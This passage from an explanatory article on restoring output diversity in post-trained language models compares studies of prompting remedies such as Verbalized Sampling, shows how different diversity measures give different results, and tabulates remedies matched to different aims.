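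Zhang and colleagues' results are also closer to those of Springer and colleagues than the papers' summaries suggest. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model. The base model scored 45.4%. After preference tuning, the model scored 10.8% with ordinary requests and about 30% with the Verbalized Sampling prompt. The prompt therefore left the tuned model with about two-thirds of the base model's variety, up from about a quarter.

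Springer and colleagues tested brainstorming and plain lists, not Verbalized Sampling, and measured the entropy of story labels. The choice of measure does matter here. Suppose a base model writes 100 unrelated kinds of story equally often, post-training reduces them to 2, and a prompt raises the number to 10.

| Measure | Base model | Post-trained | With the prompt | Share of the loss recovered |
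|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Entropy (nats) | 4.61 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 41% |
| Number of kinds | 100 | 2 | 10 | 8% |

The same prompt appears to restore nearly all the variety by one measure and to fail by another. Average distance between outputs is a reasonable guide for someone who wants a handful of ideas, but the number of different kinds of output matters more for someone generating thousands of training examples.

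Much of the difference in the size of the gains therefore comes from how they are measured, but all the direct comparisons with a base model still show a gap after prompting. Part of that gap may just be the base model's errors. A better test would draw several hundred answers per prompt from the Olmo 3 models, using plain lists, Verbalized Sampling and external dice, and count the different kinds of good answer.

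### Matching the remedy to the aim

Before choosing a remedy, a user should collect ordinary answers to the requests it will be tested on, as a baseline. Compared with that baseline, the remedy has to produce more distinct good answers in the same number of tries, or come closer to the known proportions.

| Aim | Model access | Budget | Remedy | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer, explained in different ways | Any chatbot | One request | Ask for different methods and say that the answer must stay the same | The final answers differ |
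| A few good ideas | Any chatbot | One request | A plain list that names what should vary, then Verbalized Sampling | The ideas share a premise, or the last ones are poor |
| Hundreds of good answers | A chatbot that software can call | Many requests | Lists of options with external dice | New answers repeat old kinds, or ignore the chosen plan |
| A spread with known proportions | Any chatbot, plus a random number generator | One request per answer | Draw the view first, then have the model write it | The written answers drift towards one view |
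| A spread to be learned from data | Open base model | Fine-tuning | Spectrum Tuning | Loss on new people's answers is no lower than the base model's |
| Varied writing without training | Open base and post-trained models | Running two models | Premises from the base model, answers from the post-trained one | Answers leave the request, or all premises lead to one plot |
| Many correct solutions | Open model and a reliable automatic check | Reinforcement learning | MARA or inverse probability scaling | Rare answers pass the check but experts reject them |
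| Varied answers that people like | Open model and quality ratings | Preference tuning | Prefer rare answers above a minimum quality | Readers prefer the old answers in blind comparisons |
| Lasting variety in a new model | Control of pre-training | Pre-training and fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored training | The tags vary but the answers don't |
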